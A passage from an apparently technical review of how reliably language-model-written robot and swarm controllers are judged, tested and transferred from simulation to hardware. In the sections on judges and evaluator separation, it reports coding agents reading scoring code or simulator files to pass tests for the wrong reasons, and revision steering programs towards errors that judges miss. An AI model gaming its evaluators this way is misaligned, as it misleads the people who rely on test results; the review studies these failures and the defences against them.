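A judge's errors do more damage when a system generates many programs and keeps those that pass. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate programs are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. It accepts 9 good programs and 18 bad ones, so only a third of the accepted programs are good, even though the judge's balanced accuracy is 0.85, higher than that of any judge in FailBench.

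In general, if *p* is the share of good candidates, *a* the chance of accepting a good one and *b* the chance of accepting a bad one, the share of good programs among those accepted is

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The share of accepted programs that are good depends heavily on *p*, the share of candidates that are good. GenSwarm's programs passed 56% of the time when the instruction gave only a goal. If 56% of candidates were good, 85% of the programs the same judge accepted would be good. Better code-writing models therefore reduce the problem even if judges don't improve.

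Repeated revision gives a judge more chances to accept a bad program. If a model can't solve the task but gets ten attempts, and the judge has an independent 20% chance of wrongly accepting each one, the chance that it accepts at least one is 89%. Requiring a second judge to accept the program as well helps if the two judges' errors are independent. With the same error rates, it would raise the share of good programs among those accepted from 33% to 69%. If the second judge makes exactly the same errors as the first, the share stays at 33%.

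Revision can also steer programs towards errors that the judge does not detect. Li and colleagues note that nobody has measured this systematically for program search, but they cite related results for robot arms. When researchers trained a neural controller against a learned judge, its success rate rose by 10.2 points, but the rate at which the robot handled the wrong object also rose, by 10.9 points. Another controller failed far less often after researchers tuned it using correct verdicts from the simulator. However, a vision-language judge then accepted 50% of one kind of remaining failure, up from 31%, because the tuning had removed the failures that were easiest to see.

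### Keeping the test separate from the program

One remedy is to write the tests before the code, so that nobody can fit them to what the code happens to do. Li and colleagues describe a framework by Tripathi and colleagues (2026) that refines robot controllers against organised suites of tests, written with the Python tool pytest and run in simulation. But a test written first can still misstate the request. In the half-metre example, the model would measure from the centres whether it wrote the test before or after the code.

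A separate author can catch such a misreading. In the audit by Song and colleagues, one model proposed defects and another reviewed them from pictures. The reviewer rejected about two-thirds of the 183 candidates that had passed the first model's own test, and people who checked 50 of these rejections agreed with all of them. Two models may still share habits from similar training, so a person who knows what the user wanted is a safer choice for the most important requirements.

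Held-out tests, which are unavailable during development, expose programs that work only from familiar starting positions. Wang and colleagues divide the starting positions of each task into three sets. The agent practises freely on the first, receives scores on the second, and is tested on the third only once, at the end. Li and colleagues report a rare example of held-out testing with multiple robots. Coding agents improved a planner for robots in a simulated warehouse, and the best versions raised throughput by 22% to 60% on starting conditions that the agents had not seen.

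Testing a program from new starting positions does not correct a bad success criterion. The RoboDojo tests all used unseen arrangements, and the library written with access to the scoring code still scored well for the wrong reasons. Held-out tests also become less reliable if developers keep choosing methods by their results. Jiang, Tan and colleagues call this creeping overfitting in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026). They also found that a small network that could not read the instruction scored at or near the best published results on one popular benchmark.

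The remaining option is to stop the agent from reading or changing the evaluator. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) withholds the checker's source code during evaluation, and in *HexaShell* (2026) only the benchmark's checker can report success. Wang and colleagues run their judge separately and ignore any success the program reports. Their agents still found ways around this, such as reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

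Secrecy also causes problems when the criterion includes a requirement that the instruction doesn't state. The agent that opened the drawer by 136 millimetres could not have known that 140 was required. It makes more sense to state every requirement in the instruction and hide only the test cases and the code. For a group of robots, the instruction would give the minimum distance, how it is measured and whether all robots must arrive, but not the starting positions.

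### Trials that did not run as declared

A judge can be right about what the robots did and still give a misleading result if the trial ran under the wrong conditions. *RoboFACTS* (Lorite-Mora, 2026) calls it a silent error when such a trial counts as evidence. An example is a drone flight in simulated wind that the record lists as a test in still air.

RoboFACTS is software for running multi-robot experiments. Researchers list the conditions in short files. The software checks the setup before each trial and the recording afterwards, and counts only trials that pass.

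Lorite-Mora asked two Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, to design experiments from plain-language requests. For feasible requests, all 32 designs were exactly right when the models filled in RoboFACTS files, compared with 27 of 32 when they wrote free-form scripts. One script flew the simulated drone at 4 metres instead of 1 and reported nothing unusual. The software would have rejected a RoboFACTS file with an altitude that was not on the list. Four of the five incorrect scripts came from a single request, so the size of RoboFACTS's advantage is uncertain. The experiments also involved one simulated drone or no robot, and the models did not write any controllers.

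The evidence on groups comes from a separate test with 5, 10 or 20 simulated robots, whose programs were not written by a language model. In 120 of 180 attempts, Lorite-Mora made one robot faulty, for instance by giving it the wrong mission or preventing it from moving. The software rejected all 120 and accepted the 60 without a fault. In 115 of the 120, it named only the faulty robot. This is useful with a large group, where one motionless robot may barely change an average.

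In a test with one simulated drone, two faults involving leftover simulator processes got through in all 20 attempts. The software counted these flights as valid, which made the average hovering error look 28% larger than it was. Lorite-Mora then added two checks designed for these kinds of fault, one that compares the running simulator world with the declared one and another that waits until the drone is ready to fly. Together they blocked all 15 further attempts with the same faults.

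## When a program that passed meets new conditions

A trial can run exactly as declared and still cover only a small part of the conditions the user has in mind. Someone who tests a flocking program with six robots in an empty arena may want to use it with twenty robots among obstacles. A controller's intended range is the set of conditions the user expects it to handle, and generalisation failures occur in the part of that range that the tests didn't cover. If nobody has written the range down, people can argue afterwards about whether the program failed or someone misused it.

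Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, name three changes that robot teams face outside the laboratory: unfamiliar environments, unknown partners, and a varying number of robots, some of which may join or leave during a mission. Their controllers are learned, but the same changes affect code written by a language model. The table below divides these changes further, and the failures in its last column are hypothetical.

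| What changes | Example | How a program that passed could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robots | 20 instead of 6 | On a 1-metre circle, neighbours are 31 cm apart instead of 1 m |
| Density | Same robots, smaller arena | Robots spend their time avoiding each other |
| Layout | Corridors instead of open floor | Walls separate the group |
| Starting positions | Two clusters instead of one | The clusters never detect each other |
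| Sensor noise | Less accurate distance readings | Robots swerve around obstacles that aren't there |
| Lost messages | One message in five goes missing | Robots follow different plans |
| Broken robots | One robot stops | The others wait for it forever |
| Partners | Half the robots run an older program | Each robot waits for the other to give way |

### Bigger groups

A group of *n* robots contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could collide, so 5 robots form 10 pairs and 50 form 1,225. If the arena stays the same size, close encounters increase about 120-fold, roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. If the arena grows in proportion to the group, each robot has about as many neighbours as before, and encounters increase only about tenfold. A test with more robots is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers report the size of the arena.

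Small failure rates also add up across a group. If each robot independently fails in 1% of missions, all the robots in a group of 30 succeed in only 74% of them. For all 30 to succeed 95% of the time, the failure rate per robot would have to be about 0.17%. A mission that can tolerate two robot failures would succeed 99.7% of the time at the 1% rate. These figures assume independent failures, which may be too optimistic when every robot runs the same program. A condition that makes one robot fail could make most of them fail at once, and spare robots would be little help.

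Current coding agents seem to have more trouble with larger groups, at least when they control the robots directly. In *RoboTeam*, Fan, Xie and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol control 4 to 16 simulated robot arms from camera images, in a simulation that kept running while the model worked. It completed 11 of 12 tasks with small teams, 10 with medium-sized teams and 7 with large ones. When the model received exact object positions instead of images, it completed all 12 at every team size. Its main difficulty therefore seems to have been finding objects in the images, and coordinating the arms a smaller one.

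The larger teams also had more work to finish in the same 24 hours, so the drop isn't due to size alone. Fan and colleagues ran each task once. When they repeated a third of the tasks twice, the totals differed by one or two. The model also monitored and corrected the arms throughout, so these results don't show how a finished program would perform.

In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), coding agents write the rules by which many robots find routes without blocking each other, and the compiled program then runs without a language model. The agent tries each candidate in short simulations, then runs those that remain for longer, with several random sequences of incoming tasks. These tests guard against choosing a program that works for only one sequence, but they don't by themselves ensure that it will work with more robots or when one breaks down.

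*Waggle* (2026) tests a change of size more directly, although with groups of language-model agents rather than robots. A learned coordination rule, left unchanged after training, succeeded in 68.5% of trials with 64 agents and 56.8% with 128. A simpler fixed rule fell from 15.4% to 8.6%. The learned rule kept 83% of its original success rate, compared with 56% for the fixed rule, but lost more percentage points. Studies of group size should report the success rate at each size, because either rule can appear to scale better depending on whether the loss is measured as a proportion or in percentage points.

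### Lost messages and broken robots

Researchers have tested how well other kinds of controllers work when messages or robots are lost. *Resilient Decentralized Ergodic Coverage for Scalable Multi-Robot Systems in Unknown Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes a method for spreading robots over an area and tests it in simulation with six robots. When four of them gradually dropped out, covering the area took 1.4 times as long without communication and 1.6 times as long with it. If the time depended only on the number of robots, two robots would need three times as long as six. This comparison slightly favours the method, because more than two robots were working for part of the time.

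*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (2026) reports simulations of a learned controller with 40 to 100 robots and a 20% chance of losing communication. No robots collided, partly because a separate component corrected unsafe commands.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of a finished multi-robot program written by a current coding agent. Such a test would take little work, since a few lines of code can make a simulator drop messages or freeze a robot.

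### Unfamiliar surroundings and noisier sensors

The most direct comparison of code written with and without a language model is a small classroom experiment with one simulated robot. In *Impact of LLM-Assisted Coding in Creativity and Robustness of Robot Controllers*, Baldini, Braccini and Roli (2025) gave 13 students at the University of Bologna three hours to write a controller that finds a black line on the floor and follows it as fast as possible. Seven students had to consult Microsoft's Copilot (May 2025 version) at least three times, and the other six worked without it. The researchers balanced the groups using a short test of verbal creativity.

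The students saw the formula that would score their controllers. It rewards a robot for staying on the line, driving straight and moving fast, and gives nothing whenever one of these is entirely missing. They could practise on three tracks, shaped like an eight, a heart and a hexagon. The researchers then ran each controller 100 times on each of these tracks and on each of two that the students had never seen. They repeated the tests in a pseudo-reality, a second simulation with five times as much noise that stands in for real robots.

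With the original noise, the group without Copilot had the better average on all five tracks. The Copilot group had the highest scores on the three practice tracks but lost this lead on the two new ones. When the noise was five times as strong, the Copilot group's scores dropped, while the other group's stayed roughly the same. Baldini and colleagues give these results only as plots, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

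The many runs measure each of the 13 controllers well, but the comparison is still between only seven students who used Copilot and six who didn't. A few students in each group failed to produce a satisfactory controller, and one such student can shift a group's average considerably. Even if five of the seven Copilot controllers had collapsed under noise and only one of the other six had, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. The experiment gives a reason to test generated code with noisier sensors, but it can't show that language models generally make controllers less robust. Copilot was also an assistant here, with the students deciding what to keep, and current models write much better code.

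A plagiarism detector also rated the Copilot group's programs as more similar to each other than the other group's, and students complained that asking for a different solution kept producing similar ones. Similar programs are likely to fail under the same conditions, so a system that generates many of them may be less protected against failure than it seems.

### Tuning in advance or deciding during the mission

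A controller can do well in the setting for which its designers tuned it and badly elsewhere. *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) compares such a controller with one that consults a language model during the mission. In the simulations, 4 to 10 wheeled robots search an arena for objects and bring them to the centre. The tuned controller is an established program with seven adjustable numbers, which govern decisions such as when to give up a search. The researchers tuned these numbers for six robots in an 8 by 8 metre arena, with 128 objects in clusters of very different sizes.

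In the other version, each robot queries GPT-5 mini after delivering an object, returning with nothing, or searching for a minute without finding anything. The model chooses the robot's next action from a short list, and the rest of the program stays the same.

The researchers tested both versions in 36 combinations of group size, arena size and layout, with 10 trials of each. The version with the language model collected more objects in 33 of the combinations, and an average of 70% more across all 36. It collected 142% more when the objects lay in equal clusters, 49% more when the clusters varied in size, and 19% more when the objects were scattered at random. The tuned version collected more only when the objects were scattered at random in the largest arena, and by at most 7%.

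Not all of this gap comes from a failure to generalise, because the language model also did better in the setting for which the researchers had tuned the other version. After an unsuccessful search, it could also send a robot back to where that robot had found objects earlier, which the original program doesn't allow. The tuning used 12-minute trials, while the final tests lasted 20 minutes. Isolating the effect of new conditions would require comparing the tuned version with versions tuned separately for the other settings. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues judged that this would take too much computing, at 600 hours for each version.

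The language model was also slow, averaging 6.6 seconds per answer, although the robots needed answers only occasionally. A language model could instead write the rules for these three decisions in advance, producing a code policy that people could test, but the study did not include one.

### New instances and new missions

A program may have to handle new instances of a familiar task, such as more objects in different places. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for single simulated robots in 28 environments. Coding agents and simpler methods produced 980 programs, which the researchers ran unchanged on 100 unseen instances each. Programs written with GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 86% of runs on average, and those written with Claude Opus 5 in 74%.

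Some programs failed when the number of objects changed. In one task, the robot had to sort cubes into bins. Programs by GPT-6 Astra assigned each cube to a bin by its place in the list of objects, which worked with 4 cubes but failed in every instance with 20. When the agents could read the simulator's source code, they found each cube's correct bin, and average success rose from 43% to 95%. A program that assigns robots to places in a formation could contain the same mistake and still pass every test with four robots.

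The final instances came from the same random generator that the agents had used for practice. The agents could therefore have encountered 20 cubes while still writing their programs, and more thorough testing might have exposed the faulty rule. Conditions outside that generator, such as noisy sensors, remain untested.

Jandeleit (2025), in *Training LLMs to translate Mission Descriptions in Natural Language into Controller*, a master's thesis at the University of Konstanz, went further by testing a simulated swarm on an unfamiliar type of mission. Jandeleit first used the modular design method AutoMoDe to produce 2,564 controllers for groups of 5 to 25 robots. These covered four types of mission: gathering at a marked spot, carrying objects, forming a line between two places and spreading out. Jandeleit then trained Mathstral, a small language model with 7 billion parameters, to turn a mission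 description into such a controller.

To test a model on a mission type it had not seen, Jandeleit left all gathering missions out of training and tested the model on 669 of them. In the median case, two-thirds of the robots were on the correct spot, and in the best cases all of them were. A model trained on 675 missions of all four types had the same median. Jandeleit describes the result as significantly lower than that of the best model trained on all four types, but elsewhere gives that model's median as 0.3, or less than a third of the robots. These statements conflict, so it is unclear how much leaving out the gathering missions mattered. In many of the successful missions, a light at the target made the spot easier to find.

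Jandeleit also ran AutoMoDe's best controller for gathering at a black spot on other missions of that type. It did far worse than the new controller Mathstral wrote for each one. But Mathstral had trained on those same missions, so this doesn't show that it could handle unfamiliar ones. The comparison also mixes up a model's ability to write a suitable new program for each situation with a program's ability to work in several. A language model with the first ability may be very useful even if none of its programs works in more than one situation, but robots that carry a single finished program need that program to generalise.

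In the mission that required robots to spread out, Mathstral's best-scoring controller left all five standing still. Their starting positions happened to suit the mission. If they had started in a tight cluster, the controller would have left them there. Jandeleit notes that keeping the robots still seemed to be the model's general strategy for such missions.

### Partners that run different code

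Robots in a group don't always run the same program. An operator may update a fleet gradually, or two companies' robots may share a warehouse. In the swarm that Zhu and colleagues built, robots briefly run different programs while new code spreads.

The best evidence on such mixed groups comes from games. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues had coding agents write programs for cooperative games, including the cooking game Overcooked V2 (*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, 2026). Each player acts on its own observations, and no language model runs during play. Each model wrote six programs in separate runs. The researchers paired each program with a copy of itself and with programs from the other runs, for 1,024 games per pairing. The table gives the average scores in a kitchen where the players must work out how to cooperate during the game.

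| Source of the programs | Score with a copy of itself | Score with an independent partner |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained with copies of itself | 194 | −30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

The neural network and the three model-written programs look about equally good when tested only with copies of themselves. With a different partner, the network's score falls below zero, while the programs keep more than half of theirs. This kitchen was unusually hard for the three language models. In the other five kitchens, their programs lost fewer than 20 points with an independent partner in 14 of 15 cases.

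The researchers told the agents to write programs that would work with independent partners, although the agents could practise only with copies of their own programs. Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes wrote alternative partners to test its program against. When the researchers asked only for a high score with copies, the more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between their scores with copies and with independent partners. A user who expects mixed groups should therefore say so in the request. Otherwise, more capable models might make the problem worse, because they are better at finding conventions that only copies of their own programs follow.

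Robots add difficulties that these games lack, such as collisions and lost messages. Most of the games also had only two players.

### What a success rate measures

A success rate can describe either one program or the pipeline, the whole process that turns a request into a program. Running one program 100 times estimates that program's reliability, while generating 100 programs and running each once estimates how often a newly generated program will work. GenSwarm's 81% describes a pipeline, because each trial started again from the instruction.

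An 80% success rate for a pipeline could mean that every program works 80% of the time, or that four programs in five always work and the fifth never does. With one run per program, the two cases look identical. A user could identify the program that never works with a short test, but choosing among the programs would not help if every one fails one time in five.

In real pipelines, programs written by the same model for the same task can perform very differently. In one task studied by Merler and colleagues, a robot arm had to place cubes on a shelf. The five programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 60% on average, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 100%. The weakest program never placed the cubes on the right shelf because the agent hadn't identified which shelf that was. All five programs by GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98%.

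When programs differ this much, more runs of the same few programs add little information about the pipeline. Suppose three of five programs always succeed and two always fail. Running each one 100 times gives a success rate of 60% over 500 runs, but the sample still contains only five programs, so a 95% confidence interval for the share of good programs is 15% to 95%. The Bologna experiment has the same limitation, with students in place of programs.

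Choosing the program with the best test results also tends to overstate its reliability. If ten programs each succeed 90% of the time and each gets 20 test runs, there is a 73% chance that at least one passes all 20. That program looks perfect but is no better than the others. Testing the chosen program on a fresh set of runs removes this bias.

### How much 100 runs can show

Even a program that has never failed may fail later. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance equals 5%, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*.

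| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A run here means one mission by the whole group. A hundred missions with 30 robots count as 100 runs, not 3,000, because robots in the same mission are not independent. They share a program and an arena, and one robot's mistakes often affect the others.

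The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test and the proportions in which they occurred. One program that Merler and colleagues examined, written by GPT-5.6 Sol, had to fetch a block. It solved all 80 instances that offered an easier block on another table but only 3 of the 20 that didn't, for an overall success rate of 83%. If the proportions were reversed, that rate would be about 32%.

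Rare conditions may not appear in the test. If a certain layout makes up 2% of missions, 100 random runs have a 13% chance of never including it. A program that always fails in that layout could then pass every run. The remedy is to test difficult conditions deliberately and report those results separately, so that averaging them with easy runs doesn't hide failures.

Coding agents can do some of this testing themselves. In a task where a robot presses buttons with a stick, Claude Opus 5 generated many random starting positions, picked out awkward ones, such as those with the stick against a wall, and tested its program on both these and ordinary ones. For a group of robots, the awkward cases would include the largest group in the smallest arena, two clusters that start out of each other's range, and the loss of whichever robot the others depend on most.

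## From simulation to real robots

A program can pass every awkward case in a simulator and still fail on real robots. The reality gap is the difference between a program's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour on real robots. It can have three effects, shown here with invented success rates for two programs.

| Effect | Program A, simulated → real | Program B, simulated → real | Consequence |
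|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform loss | 90% → 75% | 80% → 65% | A is still the better choice |
| Change of ranking | 90% → 50% | 80% → 70% | The simulator picks the wrong program |
| New kind of failure | 90% → 0% | 80% → 65% | A needs something that only happens in the simulator |

A uniform loss in performance is the easiest to handle, because a developer can still use the simulator to choose between programs and expect the chosen one to do somewhat worse on real robots. If the ranking of programs changes, more simulated runs only make the developer more confident in the wrong program. The simulator may not show a new kind of failure at all, such as two robots colliding and locking their wheels together.

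### Where the differences come from

The simplest simulators move a robot exactly as its program commands. Real wheels slip, and real robots take time to stop. A robot that drives at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, which is most of the 15-centimetre minimum distance in GenSwarm's crossing task. Real motors also don't deliver the exact speed requested. *Simulate Less, Expect More* (Vega, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) reports measurements of three small wheeled robots. When commanded to drive at 25 millimetres per second, they averaged about 22. At 50 millimetres per second they were only 3% too slow, so a correction measured at one speed would be wrong at the other.

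Robots' sensors can miss other robots or detect ones that aren't there. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors*, found that their robots' infrared sensors missed half of all robots 25 centimetres away and detected none beyond that. A laser sensor worked up to 2 metres, but the robots still moved too fast to detect each other reliably, so the researchers cut their top speed from 20 to 9 centimetres per second. The robots that Vega and colleagues used also had a false detection rate of 5% to 8% when no other robot was nearby.

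Messages between real robots can arrive late or not at all. If two robots drive towards each other at 0.5 metres per second each, and each receives the other's position 0.2 seconds late, the real gap is 10 centimetres smaller than the one their programs calculate.

Contact is hard to simulate because it depends on friction and on which parts touch. In the default simulator Mattson and colleagues started from, robots slid freely along walls and past each other. When real robots collided, one robot's body could stop another's wheel, and other robots then piled up behind them.

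A drone pushes air downwards, which can disturb another drone flying below it. This matters for drone shows such as those flown with SwarmGPT, a choreography system based on a language model.

Finally, real robots often have a safety layer, software that overrides the controller to prevent collisions. If the simulator lacks this layer, the controller has less control over the real robot than it had in testing.

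Contact between robots, airflow between drones and lost messages arise only in groups, so a developer who tests a program on one real robot before copying it to twenty has not tested how it handles these problems.

### Controllers that fit the simulator too closely

Well before language models wrote controllers, researchers in automatic swarm design found that methods could rank differently in simulation and on real robots. In 2014, Francesca and colleagues compared the modular method AutoMoDe with EvoStick, which evolves neural networks. EvoStick did better in simulation but worse on real robots. Hasselmann and colleagues (2021) tested a wider range of methods that evolve neural networks, and these also transferred less well to real robots than AutoMoDe did.

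The usual explanation is overfitting. A neural network has many adjustable connections, so evolution can tune it to details of the simulated robot that the real one doesn't share. A method that can only combine and adjust a few modules has less freedom to do this.

In a later study, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos, Birattari and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens between two kinds of robot. They used groups of three e-pucks and groups of three Mercators, which are about three times as large, and scaled the arenas to match. EvoStick and Chocolate, a newer version of AutoMoDe, produced 120 controllers for three missions without using a language model. The researchers ran each controller once in simulation and once on real robots.

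Both methods produced sensible behaviour in simulation. On real robots, Chocolate's controllers still worked satisfactorily, while EvoStick's usually failed to reproduce what they had done in simulation. EvoStick's controllers had also been better in simulation on the robot they were designed for, but Chocolate's were better when finished controllers were moved from one kind of robot to the other. The best results came from running the design method again for the new robot. This is quick with a language model, since GenSwarm needs about six minutes to write a new program.

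Hardware experiments are slow, so Ligot and Birattari (2020), in *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, replaced the real robots with a second simulation, or pseudo-reality. The method works as follows:

1. Generate controllers using one simulation model.
2. Build a second model that differs from it, for instance in the noise on sensors and motors.
3. Run the finished controllers, unchanged, in both models.
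4. Compare how much each design method loses and whether the ranking changes.
5. Swap the models, so that the second serves for design and the first for testing.

Ligot and Birattari found that controllers lost performance when moved between two simulation models, whichever model they were designed in. Two models can't each be more complicated than the other, so greater complexity is not the reason for these losses. The result supports the overfitting explanation over the common assumption that controllers fail on real robots because reality is more complicated than simulation.

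A pseudo-reality contains only the differences its author thought of. Changing the noise, as the Bologna experiment with student-written controllers did, can show that a program is fragile, but it won't show that wheels can lock together. The method is therefore better at predicting changes in ranking than at finding new kinds of failure.

It isn't clear how strongly overfitting to the simulator affects programs written by language models. It can happen when a model revises its program until it passes in simulation, as most current systems do, but not when the model writes the program once without seeing the simulator.

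### Making the simulated robots worse

The traditional response to the reality gap is to make the simulator more accurate. Vega and colleagues propose the opposite, which is to make the simulated robots less capable than the real ones in every respect they can. If a behaviour appears even then, the real robots should manage it too. In symbols, they hope that

*B*real(*E*) ≥ *B*sim(*E*),

where *B* is the probability that the behaviour emerges and *E* stands for the conditions, such as the number of robots and their speed.

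The researchers first measured their robots' speeds, turning rates and sensors. They then built a simple simulator with a smaller field of view and larger differences between robots. They tried many combinations of speed and turning rate in the simulator and mapped which ones led to milling, in which the robots circle a common centre. The controller was a hand-written rule that turned a robot one way when it saw another robot and the other way otherwise.

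Nine real robots milled on the first attempt, using the setting chosen from the map. Across nine hardware runs at various settings, the real robots matched the simulation in five and did better in four. Even if the settings had been a random sample, these results would be consistent with real robots doing worse than the simulation in up to 28% of cases (the 95% upper bound).

This approach can reject programs that would have worked, as those four runs show. Its central assumption also has a weakness. Vega and colleagues themselves note that differences between individuals can stabilise a group, as they do among bumblebees that start cooling their nest at different temperatures, so exaggerating such differences could make the simulated task easier. Random errors can also help, for example by freeing two robots that keep giving way to each other.

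Mattson and colleagues combined this idea with ordinary calibration. Their eight robots ran a rule with only four numbers: a forward speed and a turning speed for when a robot sees another, and a second pair for when it doesn't. A search algorithm looked for values that produced new group behaviours. It found 30 in a simulator adjusted to match the real robots, and the robots reproduced 27 of them within three attempts. It found 18 in the default simulator, and the robots reproduced only 5 of those. People judged by eye whether the behaviours matched.

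Two behaviours from the default simulator, wall following and milling, never worked on the real robots. Wall following relied on sliding along the walls without friction, and milling failed because the robots collided head-on and could not slip past each other. Vega's robots did mill, so whether a behaviour is an artefact of the simulator can depend on the kind of robot.

Mattson and colleagues also changed their physical setup to match the simulator. They fitted the robots with bump shields and built walls lower than the sensors, so that the controller could treat anything a robot detected as another robot. This is a sensible way to test a behaviour, but the controller would need changes to work in a building with ordinary walls.

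### Sixteen programs in two simulators

In *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, Juhasz and Pfister (2026) tested 16 programs that Claude Opus 5 wrote to steer one simulated four-legged robot, a Unitree Go2, through a 14 by 10 metre building. The robot had to travel to a goal and back twice within three minutes. After the first return trip, a door on the shortest route closed, which forced a detour. The program received no map, and its instructions did not mention the door.

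The researchers ran every program in two simulators. In the kinematic one, the robot is a disc that moves exactly as commanded. In the other, Isaac Sim, a fixed neural network turns the commands into leg movements, and simulated physics determines where the robot goes. Both simulators gave the program perfect distance readings and the robot's exact position, so any difference in results comes from movement and collisions.

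| | Passed with physics | Failed with physics |
|---|---|---|
| Passed kinematic test | 7 | 4 |
| Failed kinematic test | 2 | 3 |

Six of the 16 programs passed one test but failed the other. Of the 11 that passed the kinematic test, 7 (64%) also passed with physics, compared with 2 of the 5 (40%) that failed it. If the two results were unrelated, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. The kinematic test might therefore be useful for screening programs, or it might be close to worthless.

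Body shape may explain part of the disagreement. In the kinematic simulator, the robot's centre can come within 16.5 centimetres of an obstacle. In Isaac Sim, the robot is 70 centimetres long, so it would hit a wall if it turned around that close to one.

Each program came from a single request, with no chance to revise it after a simulated run, so overfitting through repeated testing can't explain why four programs passed only the kinematic test.

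Juhasz and Pfister tested whether reading a research paper helps a model write better code. For half the programs, they also gave Claude the full text of a 1994 paper on D*, a method that repairs a planned route when an obstacle appears instead of replanning from scratch.

| | Without the paper | With the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Passed kinematic test | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Passed with physics | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

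With physics, the programs written without the paper did much better (*p* = 0.041), but a developer who used only the kinematic simulator would have seen no reason to leave it out.

The researchers offer two hypotheses. One is that the model adopted the paper's goal, efficient replanning, at the expense of the task. The other is that code shaped by the paper is more fragile when the robot doesn't move exactly as commanded. Three of the eight programs could only repair an existing route, not plan a new one, and all three failed in the tests with physics. A repaired route might go out of date and keep the robot on a path that no longer exists. But two other programs that failed did include full replanning, so this can't be the whole explanation.

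Fragility explains the results better, because four of the programs written with the paper passed the kinematic test. Whatever goal the model had adopted, those programs completed the task when the robot moved as commanded.

The request included an instruction to use the paper's findings and trust the paper over the model's own memory, which may also have contributed. Without a comparison that includes an unrelated paper of similar length, it is hard to separate the effect of the paper's content from the effects of the instruction and the longer prompt.

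The experiment used one robot in one building and ran each program once with physics, so it is unknown how often the same program would pass over repeated runs. Isaac Sim is also a simulator, so the study measures the gap between two simulations, much as a pseudo-reality does. Real hardware would add sensor errors that neither simulation includes.

### What GenSwarm's hardware trials establish

GenSwarm ran on real robots, but they had no cameras or other sensors for finding each other. An external motion-capture system tracked every robot, and a central server sent each one the positions of everything within 1 metre of it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the robots' perception was emulated.

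The trials show that the whole process works, from an instruction in plain language to code running aboard several robots. They show more than a simulator can, because the programs had to work with real motors, inertia and wireless communication.

They don't show that the same programs would work with onboard sensors. A camera can't see a robot hidden behind another one, while the motion-capture system reports both. Ji and colleagues did add noise to the measurements in hardware experiments, and performance declined gradually, staying reasonably stable at low to moderate noise levels. But this noise only shifts reported positions. The sensors that Vega and Mattson measured also missed robots or detected ones that weren't there, and a program that tolerates small position errors may still fail when a neighbour goes undetected.

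Central perception also creates a weakness that onboard sensors would avoid, because all the robots lose sight of each other if the server fails.

The article's main text gives neither a success rate nor the number of robots for the hardware trials, so the trials can't be used to estimate the reality gap. The demonstration in which DeepSeek R1 rewrote the code of six real robots during a mission can't be used for this either, because one success shows that such rewriting is possible but is little evidence of how often it works.

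### A safety layer that the simulator lacked

The clearest example of a safety layer changing the results comes from controllers that no language model wrote. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, Kraus and Kuckling (2026) trained neural networks to imitate group behaviours demonstrated either by a person directing simulated robots or by previously trained controllers. They then ran each network once on three real TurtleBot 4 robots. When a collision seemed likely, a protection layer on the robots blocked the network's commands and made the robot turn on the spot until the way was clear. The simulator had no such layer.

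| Mission | What the robots should do | Effect Kraus and Kuckling attribute to the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather anywhere | Worse, because robots stopped farther apart |
| Full Speed | Drive as fast as possible | Worse, because robots slowed and turned away |
| Controlled Speed | Average 0.1 m/s | Better than in simulation |
| Standing Still | Stay in place | Little effect |
| Dispersion | Spread out | Little effect |

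The pattern makes sense for aggregation, because robots can't gather if another program turns them away from each other, even if their controller works perfectly. In Standing Still and Dispersion, the robots rarely came near each other, so that layer seldom took over.

The real robots also received a new command ten times per second, compared with once per second in simulation. Their arena was half the size, which would have led to more encounters between the three robots.

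The change in command rate could also explain the Controlled Speed result. In simulation, the networks kept the average speed near its target crudely, by stopping and starting at random. A real robot told to switch between stopping and driving ten times per second has no time to stop fully or reach driving speed, so its speed may settle somewhere in between. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of the layer.

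Kraus and Kuckling suggest that their method might transfer well if the simulator included the protection layer. Developers who use language models can do the same, since the layer is usually ordinary software that can also run in a simulator. They should also describe the layer to the model, so that it can write programs that handle losing control for a few seconds, for example by checking the robot's position again before continuing.

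### The same tasks in simulation and on hardware

The most direct way to measure the reality gap is to run the same program in simulation and on real robots. In their survey of agents that program physical systems, Li, Luo and colleagues note that researchers rarely measure whether programs that pass in simulation also pass on hardware. Two recent exceptions concern single robots.

| | ReSkill | Agentic RSR |
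|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the code | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Robot | One station with two arms | One arm, of two different types |
| Success in simulation | 72 of 80 trials | 10 of 18 tasks |
| Success on hardware | 62 of 80 trials | 8 of 18 tasks |
| Could the model intervene on hardware? | No | Yes |

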